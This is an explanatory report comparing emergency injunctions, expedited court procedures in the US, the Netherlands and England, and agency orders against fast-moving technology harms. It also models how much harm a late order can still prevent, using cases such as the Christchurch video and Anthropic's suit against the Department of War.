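# Emergency Injunctions, Expedited Courts and Emergency Agency Orders Against Fast-Moving Technology Harms

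## What emergency orders are and how they proceed

An emergency order requires someone to stop doing something, or sometimes to do something, and takes effect before a full hearing of the dispute. Courts issue many of these orders as injunctions, which carry penalties for disobedience. Regulators and ministers issue others under powers that a legislature has given them. Both kinds exist because ordinary legal proceedings are slow. A civil case in a Dutch district court can take one to three years to reach judgment, and by then the damage from a leaked trade secret or fake sexual images of the claimant would already be done.

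Whoever issues an emergency order knows less than they would if they had more time. A judge who acts within a day has often read only one side's papers and has tested none of the evidence. Legal systems accept this risk and try to limit it, mostly by restricting how long the order lasts and by making the person who asked for it liable for the damage if it proves wrong. These safeguards differ from country to country, and the differences matter a good deal when the harm comes from software or an image that thousands of people can copy in an afternoon.

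### From complaint to appeal in a US federal court

A US civil case begins when a plaintiff files a complaint, the document that sets out the allegations and what the plaintiff wants the court to do. A plaintiff who needs a quick ruling files a motion for emergency relief on the same day. The AI company Anthropic did this on 9 March 2026, when it sued the US Department of War, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* shows that Judge Rita Lin called the lawyers to a video conference the next afternoon, and that the first timetable gave the government two days to respond.

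Such a motion commonly asks for two orders in sequence. A temporary restraining order (TRO) keeps things as they are for days or weeks. A preliminary injunction follows a short hearing and lasts until the court decides the case. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs both. The University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* reprints the rule in full.

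Preliminary injunctions and TROs differ mainly in notice. A court may issue a preliminary injunction only after notice to the other side. It may grant a TRO ex parte, after hearing only the side that asks, but only if the plaintiff meets two conditions. First, sworn facts must clearly show that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the other side could answer. Harm is irreparable if money paid later could not put it right. Second, the plaintiff's lawyer must certify in writing any efforts to give notice and explain why the court should not require it. In technology cases, the usual explanation is that a warning would defeat the order. For example, the operator of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, would move it elsewhere before the hearing. State courts have their own rules, which are often close copies of the federal rule. The Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes'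 *Rule 65. Injunctions* sets almost the same two conditions.

A plaintiff with good affidavits can quickly get a very short TRO without notice to the other side, but keeping it in force is harder. The order must state the date and hour it was issued, and it expires after 14 days at most. The judge may extend it for "a like period" if there is good cause, so it ordinarily lasts no more than 28 days unless the other side agrees to more. The restrained party can ask the judge to dissolve or change the order on two days' notice, or less if the court allows. The hearing on the preliminary injunction takes priority over nearly everything else on the judge's calendar, and if the plaintiff does not go ahead with it, the judge must dissolve the TRO.

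The plaintiff must also give security, usually a bond, in an amount the judge thinks proper to cover the other side's costs and damages if the order turns out to be wrongful. The federal government is exempt from this requirement. In most federal courts, a wrongly restrained party can recover no more than the amount of the bond, so if the judge sets it too low, that party bears the rest of the loss.

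An order under Rule 65 binds only the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them, and only once they have actual notice. It does not bind a stranger who downloaded a leaked file and independently reposts it. For harms that spread through technology, this limit is probably the most consequential part of the rule. The plaintiff has to find a control point, meaning a person, company or machine that can stop the harm, and bring it within the order. The order must also describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail without referring to the complaint for the particulars, so a bare command to "stop the harm" is not enough.

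Judge Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 17 days after the complaint. The judge found, among other things, that the company was likely to win, which is one part of the four-factor test that US judges apply at this stage. The judge then issued a stay, an order that suspended the injunction for seven days so that the government could go to the appeals court. The losing side can appeal a preliminary injunction without waiting for the case to end, and it normally asks the trial judge for a stay before it asks the appeals court. The decision on a stay can matter more than the appeal itself, because a stay can suspend the injunction for months.

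Even expedited appeals can take months. The government appealed on 2 April, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put that appeal on hold to wait for a parallel case in the D.C. Circuit, where expedited briefing was already under way. On 27 August, Judge Lin decided the full California case in Anthropic's favor. The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on overlapping questions when it ruled for the government on 25 September, more than six months after a filing that gave the government two days to answer.

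### The Dutch summary procedure

Dutch summary proceedings, the *kort geding*, put an urgent dispute before one judge, who hears both sides briefly and gives a provisional judgment. A claimant can bring them without first starting a main action, and many disputes end there because neither side starts one later. Article 254 of the Dutch code, which Burrough, Machon and colleagues translated in *Code of Civil Procedure* (2025), allows them whenever a matter is urgent and the parties' interests call for an immediate measure. The judge may hold the hearing at any hour of any day, including Sunday, and may hold it outside the courthouse.

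The Dutch national court rules, *Landelijk procesreglement kort gedingen rechtbanken* (Staatscourant, 2025), set out the steps. In an ordinary commercial case, the claimant's lawyer sends in a form with a draft summons. If the matter cannot wait for office hours, the lawyer can make the request orally to a judge, and some courts keep a duty rota for this. The judge fixes a hearing as soon as possible and may ignore dates when the lawyers are unavailable. If the hearing is too soon for the normal summons period, fixing the date also shortens that period, and the claimant must tell the defendant straight away. Judgment normally follows two weeks after the hearing. In very urgent cases, the judge can give a bare ruling at once and supply the full text within two weeks.

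A Dutch defendant therefore usually gets short notice, while a US defendant facing a TRO may get none. However, Dutch judges can also issue ex parte bans, mainly in intellectual-property cases.

The *kort geding* gets its force from the fact that its judgments can be enforced immediately. An appeal ordinarily suspends a Dutch judgment, but the judge in summary proceedings can declare the judgment enforceable despite any appeal, even if nobody asked. The defendant then has to obey while appealing. The appeal must be filed within four weeks instead of the usual three months, and the higher court can suspend enforcement if a party asks. The Netherlands Commercial Court's *Rules of Procedure* (2026), which apply in an English-language chamber for international business disputes, set a general target of six weeks for decisions in such appeals. They also let the court make immediate enforcement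 conditional on security.

The judgment remains provisional, and the judge in any later main action is free to decide differently. The judge in summary proceedings must refuse a measure if the case is unsuitable for such a quick procedure. That could be an obstacle in a dispute over how an AI model behaves, which may depend on expert evidence that a short hearing cannot provide.

### The English interim injunction

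In England and Wales, the High Court can grant an injunction whenever it considers this "just and convenient", under section 37 of the Senior Courts Act 1981. An interim injunction, the counterpart of both the TRO and the preliminary injunction, lasts until trial or a date set by the judge. The applicant normally gives the other side three days' notice. If the matter is too urgent for that, a judge will hear the applicant alone, by telephone at night if necessary, and even before the claim has formally begun. The applicant must then tell the judge about the weaknesses in its own case, and the judge sets an early "return date" when the other side can argue. An applicant who hid something important risks losing the injunction for that reason alone.

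An English applicant normally gives an undertaking in damages instead of the bond a US plaintiff posts. This is a promise to the court to compensate the other side if the injunction should not have been granted, and it usually has no fixed limit. A large company gives that promise readily, but a private person trying to stop the spread of intimate images might hesitate. English law also reaches further than Rule 65 because a stranger who knows of an interim injunction and deliberately destroys its purpose can be in contempt, even without acting in concert with the defendant.

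### When an official acts first

The official who suspects a danger can issue an emergency agency order directly, whereas a court acts only at someone else's request, even when it hears only one side. The agency's order takes effect at once, and the company gets its full hearing afterwards. The US Supreme Court accepted this sequence in *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), holding that a city did not have to hear the owner before seizing and destroying food that its inspectors judged rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards and recover if the food had been sound.

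Legislatures attach conditions to such powers. One is urgency, often an imminent danger. US aviation law, for example, lets the Federal Aviation Administration issue immediate orders when it finds an emergency that affects air safety. Another condition is a time limit. Article 66 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, lets a national authority bypass the normal cooperation between regulators when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights, but the resulting measures last three months at most. Many statutes also require written reasons, or a prompt hearing once the order is in force.

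In practice, this changes who suffers from delay. A victim who needs a court order continues to be harmed until a judge signs it. A company under an agency order must obey it while seeking court review, and to have the order lifted quickly, the company must prove irreparable harm. Anthropic was in that position after the Secretary of Defense gave it three days to accept new contract terms and ordered the designation when the deadline arrived on 27 February. The designation was a procurement measure, not a safety order, but the sequence was the same, and Anthropic waited 27 days for its first ruling.

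### Who may ask

Victims and companies in all three countries can seek emergency relief for wrongs done to them, but the countries differ on who can sue to protect others. In US federal court, a public-interest group must show a concrete injury to itself or its members. Dutch law lets suitable foundations and associations sue to protect the similar interests of other people. This allowed Offlimits, an expertise centre on online abuse, to bring its case over the Grok image generator, as Golunova explains in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (2026). In England, the Attorney General can sue on the public's behalf, and statutes let local authorities and some regulators do the same in their own fields.

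US state attorneys general sue on behalf of residents, commonly under consumer-protection laws. Federal regulators can also go to court. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, has statutory power to seek temporary restraining orders and preliminary injunctions. A regulator that has no emergency power of its own, or is unsure whether its power covers a new technology, can still ask a court for an order, but it has to persuade a judge.

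### Contempt and penalty payments

American and English courts enforce their orders through contempt of court. Civil contempt pressures a person to comply, for instance through a fine that grows daily or jail until they obey, while criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. English judges can impose fines, seize assets or imprison someone for up to two years. If a party fails to perform an act that a judgment requires, US courts can also use Rule 70 to appoint someone else to do it at that party's expense, which suits technology cases rather well.

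Contempt requires a second round of litigation, in which the plaintiff has to prove the breach. Dutch judges can set a penalty in advance by attaching a penalty payment (*dwangsom*) to the order. The defendant then owes a fixed amount per day or per violation, up to a maximum, and the money goes to the claimant, not the state. Belgium and Luxembourg share the substance of these rules, since the Staatsblad's *Wet van 23 maart 1977* (1977) amended the Dutch code to match a Benelux treaty. Van der Helm (2024) explains in *De tenuitvoerlegging van het rechterlijk bevel en verbod* that these orders need some assurance of compliance because they are meant to prevent a breach of duty.

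However, the maximum limits how much pressure the penalty can apply. In the Grok case, the Amsterdam court set a penalty of €100,000 a day with a cap of €10 million, which a defiant company would reach after 100 days. The claimant would then have to go back to court for more pressure. Neither contempt nor a penalty payment has much effect on a defendant who is anonymous or has no assets or staff within reach.

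### Time, effect and the cost of error

Emergency orders can be compared on three measures: the time from harm to order, the effect on the harm, and the consequences of error. The time should be measured from when the harm starts to when the order takes effect, which can be much longer than the time from complaint to order. Anthropic's injunction came 17 days after the complaint, but the judge's seven-day stay ended 34 days after the designation.

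Effect means how much the order reduced harm. It differs from compliance because a company can fully obey an order while copies of the same image or program circulate on services the order doesn't cover. Effect is also harder to measure, since it requires estimating what would have happened without the order.

The harm from a mistaken order depends on what lawful activity it stopped and who bore the loss. Some mistakes are fairly easy to undo. According to a Dutch judgment published by IE-Forum, the carmaker Audi obtained an ex parte ban against a company called Dejavu. In February 2020, after hearing both sides, a judge annulled the ban's orders retroactively, lifted the seizures and ordered Audi to return the goods to their original places in Dejavu's premises within ten days or pay €10,000 a day, up to €250,000. Both companies appealed.

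Overblocking, which cuts off lawful services or content along with the unlawful target, is harder to repair. The people who lose a service this way are often not parties to the case, so they have no claim on the bond that Rule 65 requires, which covers only a party that the court wrongly restrained.

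## How quickly a harm spreads and how much a late order can prevent

An emergency order can prevent only harm that has not happened yet, so its effect depends on how the harm is spread over time. *Measuring Time-Horizon Engagement Effectiveness* (2026) makes a similar point about online attention: a topic that flares up briefly can draw as much attention in total as one that people discuss steadily for months. An order on the third day would come after most of the flare-up but before nearly all of the steady discussion.

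### What delay costs in four simple cases

The numbers here are illustrative, and real harms follow these formulas only roughly.

Suppose a harm comes in a burst that fades, as views of a leaked video often do. Its half-life, h, is the time in which half of the total harm occurs. In the simplest model, half of the remainder occurs in the next h, and so on, so an order at time T can prevent a share of 2^(−T/h) of the total. With a half-life of 24 hours, half of the harm occurs on the first day and about 3% on the fifth. A judge who can act within hours therefore has a strong reason to hurry. After a week, less than 1% of the harm is left to prevent, so taking time to hear both sides allows little further harm.

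Other harms continue at a constant rate for a period D. A phishing site, for example, might defraud about the same number of people each day until its operator abandons it. If an order takes effect at time T, the preventable share of the harm is 1 − T/D, so each day of delay reduces that share by the same amount.

Harm can also grow, as when a computer worm spreads from each infected machine to others. If the total harm doubles every d days, a delay of T days multiplies the harm by 2^(T/d). The table compares the three cases and includes a 17-day delay because Anthropic waited that long between its complaint and its preliminary injunction.

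| Time until the order | Burst with a 24-hour half-life: share still preventable | Steady harm over 90 days: share still preventable | Harm that doubles every 3 days: total, compared with an immediate order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 94% | 99.9% | 1.02 times |
| 48 hours | 25% | 98% | 1.6 times |
| 17 days | less than 0.001% | 81% | 51 times |
| 30 days | about one billionth | 67% | 1,024 times |

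Doubling cannot go on forever, and this changes how a late order looks. A worm that starts with 100 machines and doubles every three days infects about 102,000 by day 30. If a million machines are vulnerable, an order on that day could still spare about 90% of them, even though the damage is already a thousand times what it was at the start. A week later, only half would be left to save. (Real growth slows as targets run out, which would give the court somewhat more time.)

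None of this applies to a harm that happens all at once and can't be undone, such as the first publication of a secret or the deletion of the only copy of a database. A minute's delay can decide whether an order prevents all of the harm or none of it. The outcome depends on whether somebody learns of the plan and reaches a judge in time. If the event is equally likely to happen at any moment in the next 30 days, an order that takes two days has a 93% chance of coming first, and one that takes 17 days has a 43% chance.

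### How long online content stays active

Most social media posts have half-lives much shorter than a day. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, repeatedly recorded the view counts of about 5,000 tweets over 11 hours and again after 24 hours. The median time for a tweet to get half of its first day's views was 79.5 minutes, and the mean was 131.6 minutes. In a separate sample, viewing peaked 72 seconds after posting. By the burst formula, an order two hours after the median tweet appeared could prevent 35% of its views, and an order a day later could prevent almost none.

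Content on other services lasts longer. A 2023 survey by S. M. Graffius put the half-life of a post at 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and 8.8 days on YouTube. *Characterizing the Life Cycle of Online News Stories Using Social Media Reactions* (2013) found average half-lives of 8 and 20 hours for two classes of news article. If a video has the YouTube half-life, a court order after 48 hours could still prevent 85% of its views, and an order after 30 days could prevent 9%.

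However, the burst formula underestimates how much engagement older posts will still receive. Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, followed public Facebook posts from news providers in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The median post took three hours to collect half of its likes, shares, comments and other engagement, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research* (2025). With a three-hour half-life, the formula predicts that 0.0015% of the engagement remains after 48 hours, but 16.5% was still to come. Part of the gap arises because the formula uses the median and so ignores slower posts, but many individual posts also keep drawing some attention long after the initial rush.

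### Schneider and Rizoiu's model of resharing

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, built a model that accounts for this trickle and for copying. They used it to estimate how much harm platforms would prevent by removing harmful posts 24 hours after they appear.

The model is a self-exciting process, in which each post makes further posts more likely. A harmful post leads directly to an average of n other harmful posts, and each of those leads to n more. If n is below 1, the cascade dies out after an average of 1/(1 − n) posts, including the original. The rate of new responses to a post of age t is proportional to (t + c)^−(1+θ), where c is 30 seconds and θ measures how quickly people forget the post. The rate drops steeply at first and then levels off.

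If the platform removes a post at age T, it prevents a share s of the direct responses, where s = (c/(c + T))^θ. The model assumes that the platform also removes every harmful response when it reaches the same age. Rearranging their equations, the share of all harm that removal prevents is

n × s / (1 − n + n × s).

Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to 479,051 tweets with the hashtag #climatescam and 278,899 with #americafirst or #americansfirst, all from the second half of 2022. The climate posts had a median n of 0.75 and a half-life of about 7 minutes, and the nationalist posts had a median n of 0.44 and a half-life of about 14 minutes. At those values, removing posts after 24 hours would reduce harm by 29% for the climate posts and 13% for the nationalist ones.

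Removing posts after 24 hours prevents more harm in the climate discussion than in the nationalist one, even though the climate discussion moves faster, because each climate post prevented would have led to more posts of its own. When the medians are put into the equations, about 14% of the direct responses to a #climatescam post are still to come after 24 hours, compared with about 19% for #americafirst. Removal at that point cuts the average climate cascade from 4 posts to 2.8, but the average nationalist cascade only from 1.8 to 1.55. To prevent 20% of the harm, a platform could wait more than 24 hours in the climate discussion but only 2.2 hours in the nationalist one. Schneider and Rizoiu therefore suggest that human flaggers concentrate on the most contagious posts.

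The results probably overstate what a court order can prevent. The study observed no removals, and it assumed that harmful and harmless posts on a topic spread in the same way. It also assumed that the platform finds every harmful response, while an order that lists one web address covers much less.

### What removals have prevented

Researchers who measured actual removals got results of a similar size. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) studied Facebook posts by 2,551 US news sources around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In the weeks before the attack, the posts that disappeared had stayed up for a median of 21 hours, and their removal prevented about 21% of their predicted engagement. Facebook began removing older posts on 12 January. Among posts removed that week, those more than 30 hours old lost only 0.6%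 of their predicted engagement. These figures may overstate the effect of removals, because the researchers checked each post only once a day and so missed some engagement before it disappeared. Edelson and colleagues later estimated that removals prevented 24–30% of predicted engagement in a larger sample.

Fact-checking notes on X do much less to limit a post's spread when they are attached late. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts for which users had proposed notes (*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*). They compared each post that received a note with a weighted average of similar posts that did not. Notes attached within 12 hours reduced a post's total reposts by 24.9%, while those attached after 47 hours reduced them by 0.1%.

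A note leaves the post online, so removing the post at the same moment would have prevented more reposts. Slaughter and colleagues report the reduction both as a share of all reposts and as a share of those after the note appeared. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share of reposts that were still to come. That share was about 50% for notes attached within 12 hours, 28% at 12 to 23 hours, 11% at 23 to 47 hours, and 1% or 2% after that. The posts in this study were more popular than the average tweet, which probably explains why they stayed active so much longer. Very late notes came with faster growth in views and replies, perhaps because they drew attention to stale posts. A late court order that attracts press coverage could also draw attention to old material.

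Simulations suggest that much faster removal would prevent most of the spread. In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, a model of Twitter discussions, removing everything on a topic within 30 minutes cut total posts by 93.8%, compared with 55.6% when removal came after four hours. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated illegal posts on a network of about 10,000 accounts. Removal eliminated at least 95% of the illegal content in circulation when it took less than nine hours on average. It reduced views by about 60% when it took an average of one day, and had almost no effect beyond 46 days.

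That 60% is well above the measured results, but the two are not directly comparable. Truong and colleagues gave each post a random lifetime, so with an average of one day, the platform removes about a third of posts within ten hours. Their simulated users also see only what the accounts they follow share, whereas real platforms recommend posts from strangers too. For a post that a platform removes about a day after it appears, the measured figures of 20–30% seem the better guide.

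Court orders usually come much later than that. Truong and colleagues also examined a year of removal records that platforms filed under the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets no fixed deadline for removal. For 254 YouTube removals in the category for court orders, they estimated an average of 174 days between posting and removal. Platforms typically reported acting within 24 hours of a notification, so most of the long delays in the records probably came before anyone had flagged the content. If the same is true of the court-order cases, faster rulings would not shorten much of the delay.

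### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched the live broadcast, and none of them reported it. The first report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, according to *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019). By then it had about 4,000 views.

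Facebook removed the original post quickly, but at least one viewer had already saved a copy. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, by Facebook vice president Guy Rosen, reports that in the first 24 hours Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more that had got through. Roughly one attempt in five therefore put the video back online, at least for a while. Rosen gives no view count for those copies, so it is impossible to say how much exposure the blocking prevented.

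Facebook's software recognised copies by comparing them with the original, but people kept changing the video. Some edited it to escape detection, while others filmed a television or recorded their screen. Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct versions and began matching the soundtrack as well.

Accounts differ on how the video spread so widely. Tech Against Terrorism (2019), an organisation that works with technology companies against terrorist content, said that it went viral only after mainstream media published it. Rosen traced the wider circulation to the forum 8chan, where a user had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site before Facebook knew of the video. Many later copies showed the same browser toolbar as the 8chan recording, which is good evidence that they came from it. The toolbar does not show how much news coverage added to the spread, and Rosen also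 listed broadcasts by news outlets among the causes.

An order against Facebook would have reached only one of several points where the video's spread could be controlled. The forum Kiwi Farms refused to take the video down or help the police. According to HOPE not hate's *‘Terror doesn’t end when the last bullet has been fired’* (2019), the forum's founder told the New Zealand authorities, "You do not have the clout to eradicate a video from the Internet". The Desk (2022) reported that copies were still online in May 2022.

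That month, another gunman streamed a mass shooting in Buffalo, New York, on the video service Twitch. Twitch removed the stream in less than two minutes, faster than any court could act, but AP reported that versions of the video still spread quickly. Once someone has saved a copy, limiting its spread depends on how quickly platforms can find and remove each new upload.

### What the formulas leave out

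The largest gap in the burst formula, as the Christchurch copies show, is that it is based on a harm being one stream that an order can shut off. A saved copy can start a new burst years later. Partial control is also a serious problem when a harm keeps doubling. If an order cuts off 90% of a botnet's machines and the rest keep doubling every three days, the botnet will return to its old size in about ten days.

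Views are also an imperfect measure of harm. A person in a leaked intimate image may suffer for as long as an employer or relative could find it, even if most of the views came on the first day. This harm is closer to the steady case, so a late order may prevent much more harm than expected from view counts.

An order prevents less harm when people can turn to substitutes. Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026), in *If It Looks Like a User*, tested this in a simulation calibrated on Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. When they banned the five accounts that did most to spread low-quality posts, the remaining users partly filled the gap by resharing other low-quality sources. This removed about 21% of the ban's predicted benefit under one method of ranking accounts and about 12% under another. The same could happen when a court shuts down one app and its users turn to a rival, though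 the size of the effect would depend on how easily they can switch.

Deterrence could make a late order more useful. *X under Musk's leadership* cites research which found that the followers of prominent offensive users posted less toxic content after the platform banned those users. If a court order discouraged imitators in a similar way, its benefit would continue after the original burst had faded.

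An order can also stop the next release. Suppose a hacker publishes ten batches of stolen files, one a week, and interest in each batch has a half-life of 24 hours. An order on day 17 comes too late for the first two batches and most of the third. If it stops the hacker from publishing the other seven, it still prevents about 71% of the total harm.

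## How a judge decides before the facts are known

A fast order still requires a judge willing to sign it before either side has proved its case. US federal judges use the four-factor test that Judge Lin applied to Anthropic's request. Legal scholars have argued for decades over whether this test leads to the less harmful choice.

### The four factors in *Winter*

The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008), a dispute over naval sonar. Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of it in training off southern California because it might injure whales and dolphins. The Court held that a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must establish four things:

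- The plaintiff is likely to succeed on the merits, meaning the legal claim itself.
- The plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
- The balance of hardships between the two sides favours the plaintiff.
- The order is in the public interest.

The appeals court had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm because the groups' legal case was strong. The Supreme Court rejected that standard but decided the case on the last two factors. The appeals court had read the Navy's own figures to mean that the exercises would cause 564 physical injuries and 170,000 disturbances to marine mammals. The Navy answered that 40 years of sonar training there had produced no documented injury. The justices ruled for the Navy even assuming the harm was real, because poorly trained crews would endanger the fleet. They never decided whether the groups were likely to win.

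The majority also remarked that the Navy was not starting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment". A plaintiff could use that remark to argue for more caution about untested technology, though the remark concerned a statute meant to make agencies study environmental effects. Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, preferred a sliding scale, on which a very strong claim makes up for less certain harm.

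### When the government asks for the order

Congress can change the test for agencies that enforce its laws. When the Federal Trade Commission seeks a preliminary injunction under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, the judge weighs the hardships and the agency's likelihood of success to decide whether the order would serve the public interest. Courts have generally not required separate proof of irreparable harm, reasoning that Congress had already judged violations harmful to the public.

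Some states go further. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that when a government body is enforcing a law that provides for injunctions and will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant shows that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, the judge must compare the actual harms on both sides.

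These advantages depend on the statute's wording. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the US Supreme Court refused to let the National Labor Relations Board rely on a more lenient test, because Congress had not clearly displaced the usual four factors. Companies can cite that ruling against other agencies, although the FTC's statute contains more specific instructions for judges than the Board's does.

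When the government is the defendant, courts treat its harm and the public interest as one factor, as the Supreme Court explained in *Nken v. Holder* (2009). A company that wants to block a new law therefore has to show that its harm outweighs both the state's interest and the public's.

### Choosing the less costly mistake

A judge can err by granting an order to someone who later loses, or by refusing one to someone who later wins. John Leubsdorf argued in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1978 that the aim should be to minimise the irreparable loss expected from these two errors. Judge Richard Posner turned the idea into a formula in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *American Hosp. Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd* (1986), a quarrel between a maker of surgical staplers and its distributor. The judge should grant the order only if

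P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd.

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Each harm term also includes the harm that the same decision would do to third parties. If the two harms are equal, the plaintiff needs a better than even chance of winning. If Hp is nine times Hd, a chance above 10% is enough.

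The formula counts only irreparable harm. Lichtman (2006), in *Irreparable Benefits*, points out that this category is wider than it sounds, because money would make up for most "irreparable" harms if the court could calculate the amount and the defendant could pay it.

Suppose a software company accuses a rival of copying its code and has a 60% chance of winning. Without an order, the company will lose $5 million before trial, and damages could later restore $4 million of that, so Hp is $1 million. An order would cost the rival $3 million, and the company's bond would cover $1 million of that, so Hd is $2 million. The expected cost of a wrongful refusal is 0.6 × $1 million, or $600,000, and the expected cost of a wrongful order is 0.4 × $2 million, or $800,000. The judge should refuse the order, even though the company will probably win. A judge who also counted the repairable losses would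 compare $3 million with $1.2 million and mistakenly grant it. If the bond were $2 million, the judge should grant the order, because the rival's uncompensated loss would fall to $1 million and the expected cost of a wrongful order to $400,000.

The *Winter* test leads to the same refusal in that case (with the smaller bond), because the hardships favour the rival. The two approaches give different results when the danger is improbable but enormous. For example, hospitals with a 30% chance of winning might sue to delay a program that attackers could use to shut down medical networks. If the hospitals are right, there is a 1% chance that a release before trial will lead to $50 billion of irreparable harm, so Hp is $500 million. Delay would cost the developer $100 million that it could never recover. The formula favours the order, because 30% of $500 million is $150 million and 70% of $100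 million is only $70 million.

Under *Winter*, the hospitals fail two requirements, because neither a 30% chance of success nor a 1% chance of harm is "likely". Better lawyers might raise the chance of success enough, but not the chance of harm. The formula allows a very large harm to offset a small probability, whereas *Winter* sets a separate minimum for each factor.

Elon Musk failed to meet the first minimum when he asked a federal court to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused because a central legal question was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Under the formula, a P of one half would have made the decision depend only on which side stood to suffer more.

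*Winter*'s minimums protect defendants from plaintiffs who simply allege a big enough catastrophe. In the hospital example, the order is justified if the chance of disaster is above roughly 0.47%. A judge with a few affidavits and two days to read them can't tell a 1% chance, which would justify the order, from a 0.1% chance, which would not. But a rule that ignores every unlikely disaster is wrong in some cases, and the harm in those cases could be very large. Someone other than the judge, such as an expert agency, probably has to supply a credible probability before the formula can help with harms of this kind.

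### Objections to the formula

*Uncertainty and the Standard for Preliminary Relief* (Lichtman, 2002) objects that judges are often as unsure about the harms as about the legal claim, so they cannot correct for a shaky prediction about the trial with equally shaky estimates of harm.

Errors in estimating each side's losses matter less when they are correlated. If both sides' losses grow in proportion to the number of people who will use a disputed app, a judge who guesses twice the true number doubles both estimates, and the decision stays the same. If the losses depend on unrelated facts, the errors don't cancel out this way and can change the decision.

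A judge who multiplies the average harm by the plaintiff's chance of winning will underestimate the expected harm of refusing an order if the harm is greater when the plaintiff is right. Suppose a product has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, the plaintiff will win and will suffer $100 million of harm; if it isn't, the plaintiff will lose and suffer none. The average harm is $20 million, and multiplying that by the 20% chance of winning gives $4 million. But the average already includes that 20% chance, so the expected harm of refusing the order is $20 million. The judge has to start with the harm the plaintiff would suffer if the claim is right, which is $100 million here, and many disputes over dangerous technology have this structure.

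Lichtman adds in a later article that the formula leaves out undeserved gains. If a judge wrongly lets a patent infringer continue, the infringer may get a head start that no later judgment takes away. Lichtman argues that such gains matter even if they are seen as harmless windfalls, because they distort behaviour, for instance by giving the infringer less reason to settle or to design around the patent.

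Others object to putting numbers on justice at all. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* called Posner's approach "an abomination in theory and practice". Posner had anticipated some of this in his opinion, where he presented the formula as an aid to the usual test and said he did not intend to create a new legal standard.

Brooks and Schwartz argue in *Legal Uncertainty, Economic Efficiency, and the Preliminary Injunction Doctrine* that, before a court rules, someone whose rights are uncertain enjoys the full benefit of an activity but discounts the harm to others by the chance that the activity is lawful. Suppose an activity earns a company $10 million before trial and costs its neighbours $15 million, with a 40% chance that it is unlawful. The company expects to pay $6 million in damages, so it carries on, even though the activity does more harm than good.

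A bond that covers the defendant's whole loss can correct this. If the neighbours can get an order by promising to pay the company's $10 million should they lose, the promise costs them $6 million on average. Without the order, they expect to bear $9 million of uncompensated harm, so they will seek the order. If the activity earned $20 million, the promise would cost them $12 million and they wouldn't seek it. The chance of winning affects both figures equally, so a judge wouldn't need to estimate it.

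This works only if damages and bonds actually compensate people and victims can afford the bond. Thousands of strangers whom a program might harm can't easily pool their money, and a teenager with a fake nude image in circulation can't post a bond that covers a large company's lost revenue. Requiring a full bond would often prevent such plaintiffs from getting an order.

Scholars also disagree about how much the strength of the legal claim should count. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, argues that the main purpose of an early order is to stop either side from doing something irreversible that would leave the court without a useful remedy. On this view, judges should worry less about who will win, accept some harm along the way and adjust the order as they learn more. Early predictions are most reliable when the facts matter little and the legal question is familiar,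 and few disputes about AI fit that description. Eric Brooks (2023) takes nearly the opposite position. He notes that judges are often unsure even after a trial, yet hardly anyone thinks this entitles them to balance hardships in the final decision. He thinks judges should decide early orders mostly on the legal merits too.

Bray's argument seems stronger when the order would block the release of a file, since a judge can lift the order later but nobody can recall the file once it is public. It is weaker when the order itself does irreversible damage, for instance by silencing someone during an election.

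### Why delay counts against urgency

Plaintiffs know their own situation better than a judge does, so how quickly they act is evidence of how much harm they expect. If a plaintiff waits months and then demands a ruling in two days, the judge has a reason to think that Hp in the formula is small.

Minnesota Governor Tim Walz signed a law on 7 May 2026 that bans undressing apps, which turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic nude. The law exposes companies to civil penalties of up to $500,000 and was due to take effect on 1 August. Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged the law in a lawsuit filed on 27 July. According to Fortune (2026), xAI argued that the law had no safe harbour for companies that try in good faith to prevent such images, and that it covered even images to which the person had consented.

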